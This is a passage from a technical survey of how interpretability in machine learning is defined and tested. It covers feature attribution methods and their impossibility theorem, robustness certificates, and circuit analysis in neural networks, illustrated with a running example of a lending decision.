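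The implications of these symmetries for the lookup table are less clear. In this framework a model is a conditional probability distribution, which gives the probability of each output for each input. The rule and the table have the same distribution, so no calculation on that distribution can distinguish them. But Barbiero and colleagues also exclude models from classes with no definite structure, such as unrestricted neural networks. A lookup table can store any pattern of answers, so this standard excludes the table but not the rule. Whether the table counts as interpretable therefore depends on whether one judges the function or the kind of program that computes it.

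### The Standard Interpretable Model

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, develop the same idea into a method for building and testing models. They assume a user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time, and set three requirements:

- The model's concepts change in the same direction as the user's. If the user considers an enlarged apple bigger, the model's score for size must also rise.
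- A change that affects none of the shared concepts doesn't affect the output. If turning an apple upside down makes it no less round or small, the model must still label it an apple.
- The output depends on the concepts in a way that the user can follow, such as a straight line or a series of flat steps.

All three concern responses to changes, so the proposal mainly serves the response definition, extended to concepts inside the model. The lender's rule passes if the user understands "income" and "savings" as the lender does and accepts 30 and 20 as the edges of the steps. The table also passes because it computes the same function.

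To test the second requirement, the researchers compare the directions in which small changes to the input affect the output with those in which they affect the concepts. The violation score is 0 if the concepts account for every direction that affects the output, and 1 if they account for none. The formula doesn't work on the lender's program because small changes almost never affect its decision, so there are usually no directions to compare and the formula divides zero by zero.

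The formula is more useful for language models. When Qwen2.5 wrote out its reasoning along with an answer, the score was above 0.8, which suggests that the answer depended largely on information the written reasoning did not capture. The researchers also tested Steerling-8B, a language model built on about 33,000 labelled concepts. The score fell below 0.1 once they included the 500 or so most active concepts. That is good evidence that the concepts affect the output, but nobody can easily keep 500 concepts in mind. Restricting the model to 16 brought the score almost to zero but made the model's predictions worse.

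The evidence from Barbiero and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. They trained small language models on simple stories, using 623 concepts. A model restricted to those concepts had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a "residual", a part that can use information the concepts leave out, closed most of the gap. When they switched off the residual in their own best design, the perplexity returned to roughly the restricted model's level, so the extra accuracy came from a part of the model that the concepts do not explain.

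### Keeping a record of the evidence

*GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) sets out a "General Framework for Generating Explanations" but does not offer a measure of interpretability. It defines a model's interpretability as how well an observer can understand the structures or mechanisms relevant to a question, and an explanation's interpretability as how well its recipient can understand it. A developer might understand every line of the lender's code and still send an applicant a letter that the applicant can't understand.

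Under the framework, the analyst completes a checklist for each claim in an explanation, recording where the claim came from, what operation produced it, which earlier claims it relies on, and its scope, assumptions and limitations. Reading a rule that the program uses and fitting a rule to its outputs count as different kinds of operation. The claim "It approves anyone with an income of at least 30" would therefore have a different record for each of the lender's programs, because the analyst read it in the original program's code but inferred it from the table's stored answers. The record would also show whether someone had relied on the published rule without checking the deployed one.

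The framework can work with either definition because it separates evidence about mechanisms from evidence about responses. But a complete record can still contain a false claim, for example if the analyst misreads the code. Zhong describes the definitions as "capacities, not guarantees of fidelity, causal validity, or user benefit", all of which need separate tests.

### Judging interpretability by the decisions it enables

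Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, evaluate research instead of models. They call interpretability work actionable if its findings lead people to make decisions they otherwise wouldn't, for some purpose outside interpretability research. They rate the work on how precisely it specifies an action and how much evidence shows that the action helps. Researchers who follow their checklist choose a goal and an audience, propose an action, test it in realistic conditions and compare the results with those of simpler methods.

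The comparison matters because a finding can be true and still add nothing. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark in which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

By this standard, learning that the lender uses a table is of little use to a refused applicant but valuable to an engineer who has to raise the income threshold from 30 to 35, because the engineer must edit 100 entries instead of one number.

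Like Dhurandhar and colleagues' formula, this approach rewards usefulness, but people can make a good decision for a mistaken reason. Orgad and colleagues partly guard against this with a separate criterion, faithfulness, which requires that changing the components named in an explanation produces the predicted effects and leaves unrelated behaviour alone. They note that an explanation can be faithful without being understandable. David Bau and others object that nobody can yet know which discoveries will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues reply that exploratory work should continue and that not all research has to lead to action immediately.

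### Whether a universal definition is possible

According to Barbiero and colleagues, Kevin Murphy says in his 2023 textbook that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will, because what counts as interpretable depends on the user and the task. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) supports part of this view. It says that interpretability depends on a given person's ability to understand how a predictor decides from the predictor alone, and concludes that the notion is subjective and too domain-dependent for restrictive definitions.

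In the position paper on symmetries, Barbiero and colleagues reply that a definition can be universal and still mention the user. Three of their four symmetries include a user, so the same formula can give different answers for the student and the researcher. This is a good answer to the claim that interpretability can't be defined mathematically because it depends on the user, since distance also depends on the starting point and has a mathematical definition.

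The formula is less helpful to an examiner who has a real person to assess, because it takes as given the set of models that the person can reason about, and Pan and Zhang gave up on describing human reasoning in that much detail. *The Standard Interpretable Model* sets requirements that can be settled by calculation, without a user study, once the assumptions about the user are fixed. It leaves it to experiments to determine whether a real person can predict the model's behaviour on new inputs.

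## What mathematics shows about measures of sensitivity

Few people who use a complex model can try enough inputs to learn how it responds. Many rely instead on feature attributions, which score each part of the input, and hope the scores will show which changes would matter. If they did, people could meet the response definition without testing many inputs. The most popular attributions have exact formulas, so researchers can prove what a person can and cannot learn from them.

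### Four ways to score a feature

*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses a model that is simple enough to work out by hand:

*g* = *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>

Suppose *g* is a credit score, *x*<sub>1</sub> is an applicant's points for income, and *x*<sub>2</sub> is the number of months the applicant is behind on payments. An applicant with 16 points who is 4 months behind has a score of 0. Falling another month behind would lower the score to −9.

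The gradient lists the output's rate of change with respect to each feature, ∂*g*/∂*x*<sub>j</sub>. For this applicant, it is 1 for income and −8 for arrears. It is exact for very small changes and less reliable for large ones. If the applicant cleared all the arrears, the gradient would predict a gain of 32, but the actual gain would be 16.

The gradient is also zero wherever the output is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output would be different if *x* were 0. They propose Integrated Gradients to avoid this problem. The user chooses a baseline *x*′, an input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the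 actual input and adds up the gradients on the way:

IG<sub>j</sub> = (*x*<sub>j</sub> − *x*′<sub>j</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*<sub>j</sub> dα

For the arrears, this is the baseline value squared, minus 16. A baseline of no arrears gives −16, and a baseline of six months gives +20.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, adapts a formula from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output when the features in a set *S* keep the applicant's values and the other features take values from the data. A feature's SHAP value is the average change in *v* when that feature joins the set, over all the orders in which the *d* features could join:

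φ<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every set *S* that leaves out feature *j*. Suppose applicants have 10 income points on average, and their arrears range evenly from 2 to 8 months, independently of income. The square of the arrears averages 28, so with neither feature fixed, the average output is 10 − 28 = −18. Fixing the arrears at 4 raises it to 10 − 16 = −6, a change of +12. If income is fixed first, fixing the arrears raises the output from −12 to 0, also a change of +12. The SHAP value for arrears is therefore +12. If the arrears in the data ranged only from 2 to 5 months, the SHAP value would be −3 for the same applicant and the same model.

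This calculation replaces the missing features without regard to the fixed ones. Another version of SHAP draws them only from cases that share the fixed values. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two versions give the same results only when the features are independent.

LIME, published in 2016, samples altered inputs near the actual one, runs the model on them, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to closer inputs. The scores are the linear model's coefficients. If the altered inputs lie symmetrically around this applicant, the coefficient for arrears is −8.

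| Method | Score for four months of arrears |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −8 |
| LIME, with symmetric samples | −8 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of 0 months | −16 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of 6 months | +20 |
| SHAP, arrears in the data from 2 to 5 months | −3 |
| SHAP, arrears in the data from 2 to 8 months | +12 |

All six numbers are correct by their own definitions. A SHAP value of +12 means that four months of arrears is better than usual among these applicants, not that further arrears would help. An applicant who read it that way and fell further behind would lower their score. Attribution methods often disagree widely on real models too. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

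### Completeness and linearity

Sundararajan and colleagues judged attribution methods by axioms because they could not find a satisfactory experimental test. When a test gave a strange result, they could not tell whether the cause was the attribution method, the model or the unnatural inputs that the test had created.

An attribution method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. For SHAP, the average output takes the place of the baseline output. In the credit example, the SHAP values are 6 for income and 12 for arrears, which add up to 18, the difference between the applicant's score of 0 and the average of −18. The gradient is not complete, because its components, 1 and −8, add up to −7 whatever the baseline.

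The version of linearity that matters here applies to models that add together separate functions, each of which uses one feature. It requires each feature's score to equal the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both axioms.

Integrated Gradients also satisfies an axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance, which requires two networks to receive the same attributions if they return the same output for every input. They consider a method that violates this axiom faulty, because its scores would depend on unimportant details. But under the axiom, the lender's rule and the lookup table must receive identical scores. Such an attribution cannot show how a program reaches its decisions, so its value depends on how well it conveys the program's responses.

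*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that no complete method can always give features a score of zero when small changes to them don't affect the output. Its example is a model that returns 1 if *x*<sub>1</sub> is at least 0, and otherwise returns 0. When *x*<sub>1</sub> is well above 0, small changes to any feature leave the output at 1, so every score should be zero. But if the baseline output is 0, completeness requires the scores to add up to 1.

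The lender's approval of an applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 25 has the same structure. With a baseline of zero for both figures, SHAP gives each a score of ½, and it would give the same scores if the lender required both figures to reach their thresholds. But cutting the income to zero would lead to a refusal only under that stricter rule. Under the lender's actual rule, the savings alone are enough for approval.

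Integrated Gradients gives different scores for the two rules, but these scores are no better as a guide to how the output responds to changed inputs. As the inputs rise from zero to the applicant's figures, income reaches its threshold just before savings do. If a programmer smooths the thresholds slightly so that gradients exist, income receives all the credit under the lender's rule, and savings receive all of it under the stricter rule. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar disagreement over min(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) and call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

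### Saliency maps that barely depended on the model

An attribution should at least depend on the model it is supposed to explain. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and comparing the saliency maps before and after. They randomised the layers cumulatively in one version and one at a time in another. The gradient of a linear model *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> passes this test because its components are the weights.

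According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of the field, two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps did not depend on the model's parameters or its training data. These maps can look convincing because they trace the edges of objects, but an edge detector can do that without a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so there was nothing meaningful to learn, and checked whether the maps changed.

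*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) accepts the principle behind the test but disputes the conclusions about particular methods. In its experiments, each image contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and one network learned to recognise the shape while another learned to recognise the digit. A good map should highlight whichever object determines the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks, so the original failures may have come partly from the choice of task. Researchers still use the test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier.

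Passing shows only that the scores depend on the weights. In the credit example, altering the model would change the SHAP values, but their signs could still lead the applicant to change an input in the wrong direction.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that this kind of failure is general. For any complete and linear attribution method and any moderately rich class of models, including neural networks, a person who sees only the scores at one input may do no better than random guessing at predicting how the model behaves near that input.

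The proof relies on being able to change a model far from the input without changing it nearby. The table gives output values for three models with a single feature, an input of 5 and a baseline of 0. Each model's output follows straight lines between these values.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 4 | Output at 5 | Output at 6 | Integrated Gradients score at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising near 5 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
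| Falling near 5 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Flat near 5 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With one feature, completeness alone determines the score, because no other feature can receive credit. The score must equal the output at 5 minus the output at 0, which is 1 for all three models. The same construction works for SHAP, with the average output in place of the output at the baseline. Reshaping each function outside the range from 4 to 6 until its average over the data is −1 makes all three SHAP values 1.

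Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because adding any functions of the other features to each of these models leaves the original feature's score at 1.

Now suppose a test takes the scores and returns a verdict of "rising" or "falling". It may use randomness, so let *q* be the probability that it returns "rising" when it receives these scores. Because the two models have the same scores, the test is right about the rising model with probability *q* and about the falling model with probability 1 − *q*. These probabilities always add up to 1, so no test that uses only the scores can do better than ignoring them and tossing a weighted coin.

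The theorem does not apply to every class of models. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so it cannot be changed far from a point without also changing near that point. For a linear model, the SHAP value is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average, so anyone who knows that difference can recover the weight unless the difference is zero. The construction also requires the baseline, or some of the data used to compute the average, to lie outside the neighbourhood.

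The theorem shows that a rich class contains misleading models, but not how common they are. Even an ordinary model can mislead. For example, if a model computes *x*<sup>2</sup> and the data are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the SHAP value is *x*<sup>2</sup> − ⅓, and its sign matches the sign of the slope for exactly half of the inputs.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both of the theorem's conditions, and because they do, their scores can fail to show how the model's output responds to changed inputs. Sarpong and Commey describe a different kind of result when they summarise the theorem as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions.

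### How the scores performed on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested experimentally whether ordinary training produces networks on which the scores fail. They trained networks on tabular data and on images, and set two tasks about how the output responds when one feature changes within a limited range.

The first task was to decide whether to raise or lower a feature. A refused applicant faces this question when choosing what to change before applying again. The correct answer depends on whether the model's average output is higher for values just above the current one or just below it. The second task was to decide whether the output depends on the feature at all within the range. A developer might ask this about a feature that should be irrelevant, such as the background of a medical image.

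SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all of these tests. This is stronger evidence against using them for such tasks than the theorem alone, since nobody had designed the networks to mislead. But the experiments covered only these two tasks and a limited choice of datasets, so they cannot establish how often the scores fail in general.

The gradient and LIME did better in some of the tests. The theorem does not rule this out, because the gradient is not complete and LIME generally isn't either. Both also measure something closer to what the tasks require. The gradient gives the correct direction whenever the range is small enough that the output only rises or only falls, and LIME fits a slope to outputs from nearby inputs. Over a wider range, a network's output may rise and fall several times, so one slope cannot describe it.

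### The reply that SHAP measures height

*InstaSHAP* (2025) replies that the critics tested SHAP for something it was never meant to measure. It argues that a SHAP value describes how far a feature raises or lowers the output compared with the average, and that asking it for a slope is "ill-posed". The paper considers the function cos(2π*x*<sub>1</sub>) + sin(2π*x*<sub>2</sub>), with both features distributed uniformly from −1 to 1. At *x*<sub>1</sub> = ¼, the SHAP value for *x*<sub>1</sub> is zero because the cosine equals its average, but the slope with respect to *x*<sub>1</sub> is about −6.3, which is as steep as it gets. A SHAP value of zero at one point therefore does not show that the function ignores *x*<sub>1</sub>.

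The paper's remedy is to calculate SHAP values over a feature's whole range and plot them as a curve. It argues that the curve makes it easy to answer all the questions Bilodeau and colleagues asked, and that this doesn't contradict their theorem, which concerns scores at a single input.

The reply is right about what SHAP measures, but by its own account one SHAP value does not give the response. The remedy also takes more work than necessary. Because SHAP is complete, the scores at each point on the curve add up to the model's output minus a constant. Anyone who has all of those scores could have obtained the outputs directly and read the response from them.

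*InstaSHAP* also proves that these curves identify the model completely only if it is additive, meaning a sum of functions that each use one feature. Many useful models are not additive. On a bicycle-hire dataset, an additive model left 17.4% of the variation unexplained, compared with 6.59% for an ordinary neural network, partly because the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day.

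Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, show how such interactions can mislead a doctor. They trained a model to predict heart disease and plotted the SHAP values of age for one patient and the 50 most similar patients. The predicted risk fell when they increased only this patient's age, but a doctor might expect it to rise because the SHAP values in the plot rose with age. Changing the age can also change the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, which a plot for age alone does not show.

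They add two lines to the plot, marking the largest and smallest changes in prediction they found by varying the age of each patient in the group. The doctor can use the curve as an approximate guide to the model's response if the lines are close together, and can see that it is unreliable if they are far apart. The useful information about responses therefore comes from running the model on changed inputs.

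### Limits that also apply to the gradient

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to the gradient, but the gradient has other limits. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much an explanation adds for someone who already knows the model's output for one input. They start with all the functions the model might be, given what the person knows, and remove those that don't fit the explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set of functions is less complex than the original set, where complexity is measured by how well a set can fit randomly chosen labels.

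If the person knows that the model is linear, the gradient is as informative as possible, because a linear function is completely determined by its gradient and its output at one input. The gradient is not informative at all if the person knows only that the model is differentiable and that its outputs lie between −1 and 1. The proof takes the function that best fits the random labels and changes it in a tiny region around the input so that its gradient there matches the one in the explanation. This doesn't affect the function's values at the labelled points, so it fits the labels as well as before.

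A model can stay very close to a straight line and still have tiny, steep ripples, so its gradient at one point may reflect only a ripple. Gradients are informative when the model's slope and curvature are limited. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP, which is not informative about decision trees in general but is informative about shallow ones.

These proofs use a demanding standard because they allow every function consistent with what the person knows. Training may favour smoother functions, which would make a gradient more useful in practice than in the worst case. But the person would need other evidence of how smooth the model is, because the gradient at one input does not show this.

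Two further results concern uses of attributions beyond describing one model's responses. When features are strongly correlated, retraining can produce equally good models that rely on different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of the features can then be faithful to each model, stay the same for all of them, and order every pair. This is a problem for scientists who want to discover which features matter in the world, but it does not rule out a faithful ranking for a single model.

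*Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify heart recordings, found this kind of instability. Attribution maps from networks trained with different random seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52. Two equally accurate networks can still compute different functions, and then their attributions ought to differ. The low correlation therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with implementation invariance, although the study treats it as a conflict.

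*Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes the gradient, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients for giving importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with what the model predicts. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus background noise, and another records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so the second has a weight of −1 even though it is unrelated to the signal. That weight correctly describes how the model's output responds to the second reading, and it would mislead only someone who took it to mean that the reading is related to the signal.

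The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues assumes that a method is complete and linear. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which scores the internal parts of language models, is neither, so the theorem does not apply to it. Its calculations depend only on how the scores compare with one another, so adding the same number to every score makes no difference. The total of the scores therefore cannot represent a change in the model's output. Treating the scores as measures of response still requires separate evidence.

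### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on suitable inputs. They show that this simple approach can outperform many attribution methods and that one can calculate its reliability if the model's rate of change never exceeds a known limit *L*.

Suppose a lender's model gives a score between 0 and 1, and an examiner wants to know whether changing an applicant's income by up to €10,000 can change the score by at least ε = 0.05. Suppose also that the score never changes by more than *L* = 0.1 for each €1,000 of income. If some income changes the score by 0.05, the score cannot return to its original value within less than ε/*L* = 0.5 thousand euros, or €500, of that income. Every query in a surrounding stretch of incomes up to €1,000 wide would therefore reveal a change.

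The whole range is €20,000 wide, so one randomly chosen income has a 5% chance of landing in that stretch. The chance that at least one of *n* queries does so is

1 − (1 − 0.05)<sup>*n*</sup>

The chance that at least one of 100 queries shows a change is 99.4%. Like the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues, this calculation assumes that the stretch has its full width of 2ε/*L*. If the largest change occurs at the edge of the range, half of the stretch may lie outside it. The chance then falls to 2.5% for each query and to 92% for 100 queries. There are no false alarms, because no query will show a change if the score does not depend on income within the range.

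With one feature, the examiner can do better by spacing the queries evenly. If 22 queries cover the range from end to end, every income is within €477 of one of them, and the score changes by less than 0.048 over that distance. If all 22 queries return the original score, the examiner has certified that no income in the range changes it by 0.05.

The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. It also depends heavily on how smooth the model is and how small a change the examiner needs to detect. An evenly spaced grid with 22 values for each of ten features would need 22<sup>10</sup> queries, or about 27 trillion. For an image with hundreds of pixels, this approach is infeasible unless the examiner changes only a few features at a time.

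The examiner also needs to know *L*. The original lending program has no such limit, because its decision jumps from "refuse" to "approve" at a threshold. A neural network usually has one, but it can be difficult to calculate exactly, and a cautious estimate may be high enough to require far more queries.

### Certifying a whole region

Robustness verification replaces queries with a proof that covers every input in a region. The simplest method uses the same limit on the rate of change. If the lender approves any score of at least 0.5, an applicant scores 0.8, and the score changes by at most 0.1 for each €1,000 of income, then changing the applicant's income by up to €3,000 cannot lead to a refusal.

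Another method calculates the range of values that each unit in a network can take. Suppose a unit subtracts *x*<sub>2</sub> from *x*<sub>1</sub> and replaces any negative result with zero. The network doubles the unit's value, subtracts 1, and approves the applicant if the result is positive. If *x*<sub>1</sub> is between 2 and 3 and *x*<sub>2</sub> is between 0 and 1, the unit's value must be between 1 and 3, so the final result is between 1 and 5. These few steps prove that the network approves every applicant in the region, which contains infinitely many possible inputs.

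Calculations of this kind can fail to certify outputs that are constant. If two units carry the same value *x*, between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but a method that tracks only the range of each unit gives a range of −1 to 1 for the difference. So a verifier's failure to certify a region does not show that the output changes there.

A counterfactual input can also provide a certificate if it is the closest one. Günther and colleagues (2025) point out that if the nearest input with a different label is at a distance *r*, every input closer than *r* must have the original label. For the lender's applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 25, the nearest refusal in whole thousands is an income of 29 and savings of 19, at a distance of about 12.5. The program therefore approves every application closer than that. But most algorithms search for a nearby input with a different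 label without proving that it is the nearest, so their results do not give this guarantee.

In 2026, Günther and colleagues proposed explanation cards, which put certificates of this kind into words. In one example, a decision tree trained on German credit data refuses an applicant who has no savings, and the card recommends saving 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice remains valid for any larger amount, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Changes to housing do not invalidate the advice, but changes to other features, such as the applicant's job, might. An applicant can plan much more safely with these limits than with the recommendation alone. But the card does not explain why a checking account matters, and the applicant may find the condition baffling.

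A certificate can rule out adversarial examples within its region, which no amount of sampling can do for a complex network. In that respect it is the strongest evidence available under the response definition. But it is not evidence about how the model decides. For example, the lender's program approves every applicant with an income from 35 to 45 and savings from 22 to 28. So would a program that required both figures to reach their thresholds, a program that approved everybody, or the lookup table. A verifier could issue the same certificate for all four.

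The certificate also does not apply to inputs outside the region. Three of these programs would refuse an applicant with an income of 10 and savings of 10, but the certificate does not show which three. Extending the region to every postcode would still not reveal the hidden rule that refuses applicants from one postcode if their income is above 200, because the region contains no incomes that high.

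## What mathematics and exhaustive search show about accounts of the mechanism

Understanding how a neural network decides requires an accurate account of the steps between input and output, which a certificate about outputs doesn't provide. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of these steps, work out such an account from the network's parameters and its activations (the values its units take on each input), and then test it. They have listed every candidate account of some very small networks and found that the usual tests can accept thousands of conflicting ones.

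### How researchers find and test a circuit

A language model that reads the sequence A B C A B should predict C, because C followed B the last time. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how researchers explained this behaviour in a small two-layer model. They traced it to two attention heads, parts that move information from one position in the text to another. One head records at each position which item came just before. At the second B, the other head locates the item recorded as following a B, which is C, and copies it. This account identifies a circuit and describes what each part does and how the parts work together.

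The main tool for finding circuits is activation patching. Suppose a model reads "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" and correctly continues with "Juana". A researcher also runs the model on a version with different names. They then repeat the original run, but replace one part's activations with those from the altered run and let the rest of the model compute as usual. If *M* measures how strongly the model favours "Juana", the part's effect is

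*s* = *M*(original run) − *M*(run with the part replaced)

A large effect means the part matters for this behaviour. The automated method ACDC applies the same idea to connections between parts. It works backwards from the output and removes every connection whose replacement changes *M* by less than a chosen threshold. The remaining connections form the circuit. A faster method uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once, but these estimates are less reliable for large changes. Other researchers first replace some of the model's layers with a stand-in built from features that are easier to name, then look for circuits in it. The stand-in only approximates the original layers, so they may miss some of the mechanism.

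A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it damages the behaviour. It is sufficient if it still reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the model takes its values from an altered input. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

These tests show which parts matter, but not what they do. To test a claim about what a part does, researchers use interchange interventions. They run the model on two inputs, copy the activations thought to represent one variable from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

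### Counting every explanation of a small network

XOR is a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The following network computes it with two internal units:

*h*<sub>1</sub> = *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>

*h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − ½)

output = 3*h*<sub>1</sub> − 4*h*<sub>2</sub>

| Inputs | *h*<sub>1</sub> | *h*<sub>2</sub> | Output |
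|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1½ | 0 |

A researcher might say that *h*<sub>1</sub> computes OR, because it is above zero when at least one input is 1, and that *h*<sub>2</sub> computes AND, because it exceeds 1 only when both inputs are 1. The output is then "OR but not AND". Another researcher could choose different thresholds and say that *h*<sub>1</sub> computes AND, because it reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, and that *h*<sub>2</sub> computes OR, because it is above zero when at least one input is 1. The output is still "OR but not AND", but with the functions of the two units swapped. Both readings fit all four combinations of inputs.

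An interchange intervention can distinguish the two researchers' readings. Suppose they run the network on 0, 0 but copy in the value of *h*<sub>2</sub> from the run on 0, 1, which is ½. The output is −2, which counts as 0 if only outputs above ½ count as 1. If *h*<sub>2</sub> computes AND, the copied value still means "no", so the output should be 0. If *h*<sub>2</sub> computes OR, the copied value means "yes", so the output should be 1. The second researcher's reading therefore fails, while the first researcher's passes every test of this kind.

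In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether such tests always leave a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR and searched for explanations in two ways.

They began one search with circuits. They tested every possible circuit as a standalone network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each, they listed the ways to read its units as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They found 45,543 readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

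In the other search, they started with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of units that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. Both algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and their steps could be matched to units in the network in 159 different ways. So although the stricter test settled the two-unit example, it did not show which algorithm this network used or where.

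Some of these explanations describe the same algorithm and differ only in where they locate it in the network. That difference may not matter to someone who wants to know what the network computes, though it would matter to an engineer who wants to edit the network. The difference between the two algorithms is harder to dismiss, because they are different accounts of how the network gets its answer.

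The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and units rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are undercounts because the researchers left out the largest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Choosing the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate.

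Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks. Large networks learn far more tasks than that, so they might have fewer explanations for each behaviour than their size would suggest. But a test on a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, found no sign of this. The network's final layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits, so the whole network must have either no perfect circuit or at least that many. Nobody can list every explanation of a large language model, and these experiments do not establish how many there are. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

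### Two routes to the same answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces much of this ambiguity to overdetermination, which also made the lender's approval hard to explain. Its simplest example is a model that copies its input *X*, either 0 or 1, into two parts, *A* and *B*, and returns 1 if either part is 1. If a researcher sets *B* to 0, *A* still reproduces every output. The same is true of *B* when *A* is set to 0, and of the circuit containing both. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the one with both parts but gives no reason to choose between *A* and *B*, because swapping them leaves the model unchanged.

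More interventions resolve this case. If the researcher sets *A* to 1 when the input is 0, the model returns 1, but the circuit that contains only *B* predicts 0. Setting *B* to 1 rules out the circuit that contains only *A*. That leaves the larger circuit, which a researcher who preferred small circuits would have rejected. In a large network, however, backup routes may operate only in some contexts, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions will reveal them.

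The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Regions of its brain seemed to respond because the analysis, a standard one, made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Interpretability methods have likewise produced plausible explanations for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing.

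The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the model an explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. If several explanations fit equally well, they would report all of them. They would also apply the same method to *B* randomised copies of the network and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (*B* + 1)

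With 100 copies, the lowest possible *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. If ten copies score as well as the real network, *p* is 11/101, or about 0.11, which is weak evidence that the method has found anything the network learned.

In one experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, a language model. The classifiers beat random guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on randomised copies of BERT. Their success was therefore not evidence that training had taught the model to represent sentiment. For parts of speech, classifiers trained on BERT's middle layers did do significantly better than those trained on the randomised copies.

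Comparing a trained network with random ones guards against explanations that would fit an untrained network equally well, but it does not distinguish between explanations that all fit the trained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges this limit and calls the comparison a low bar.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

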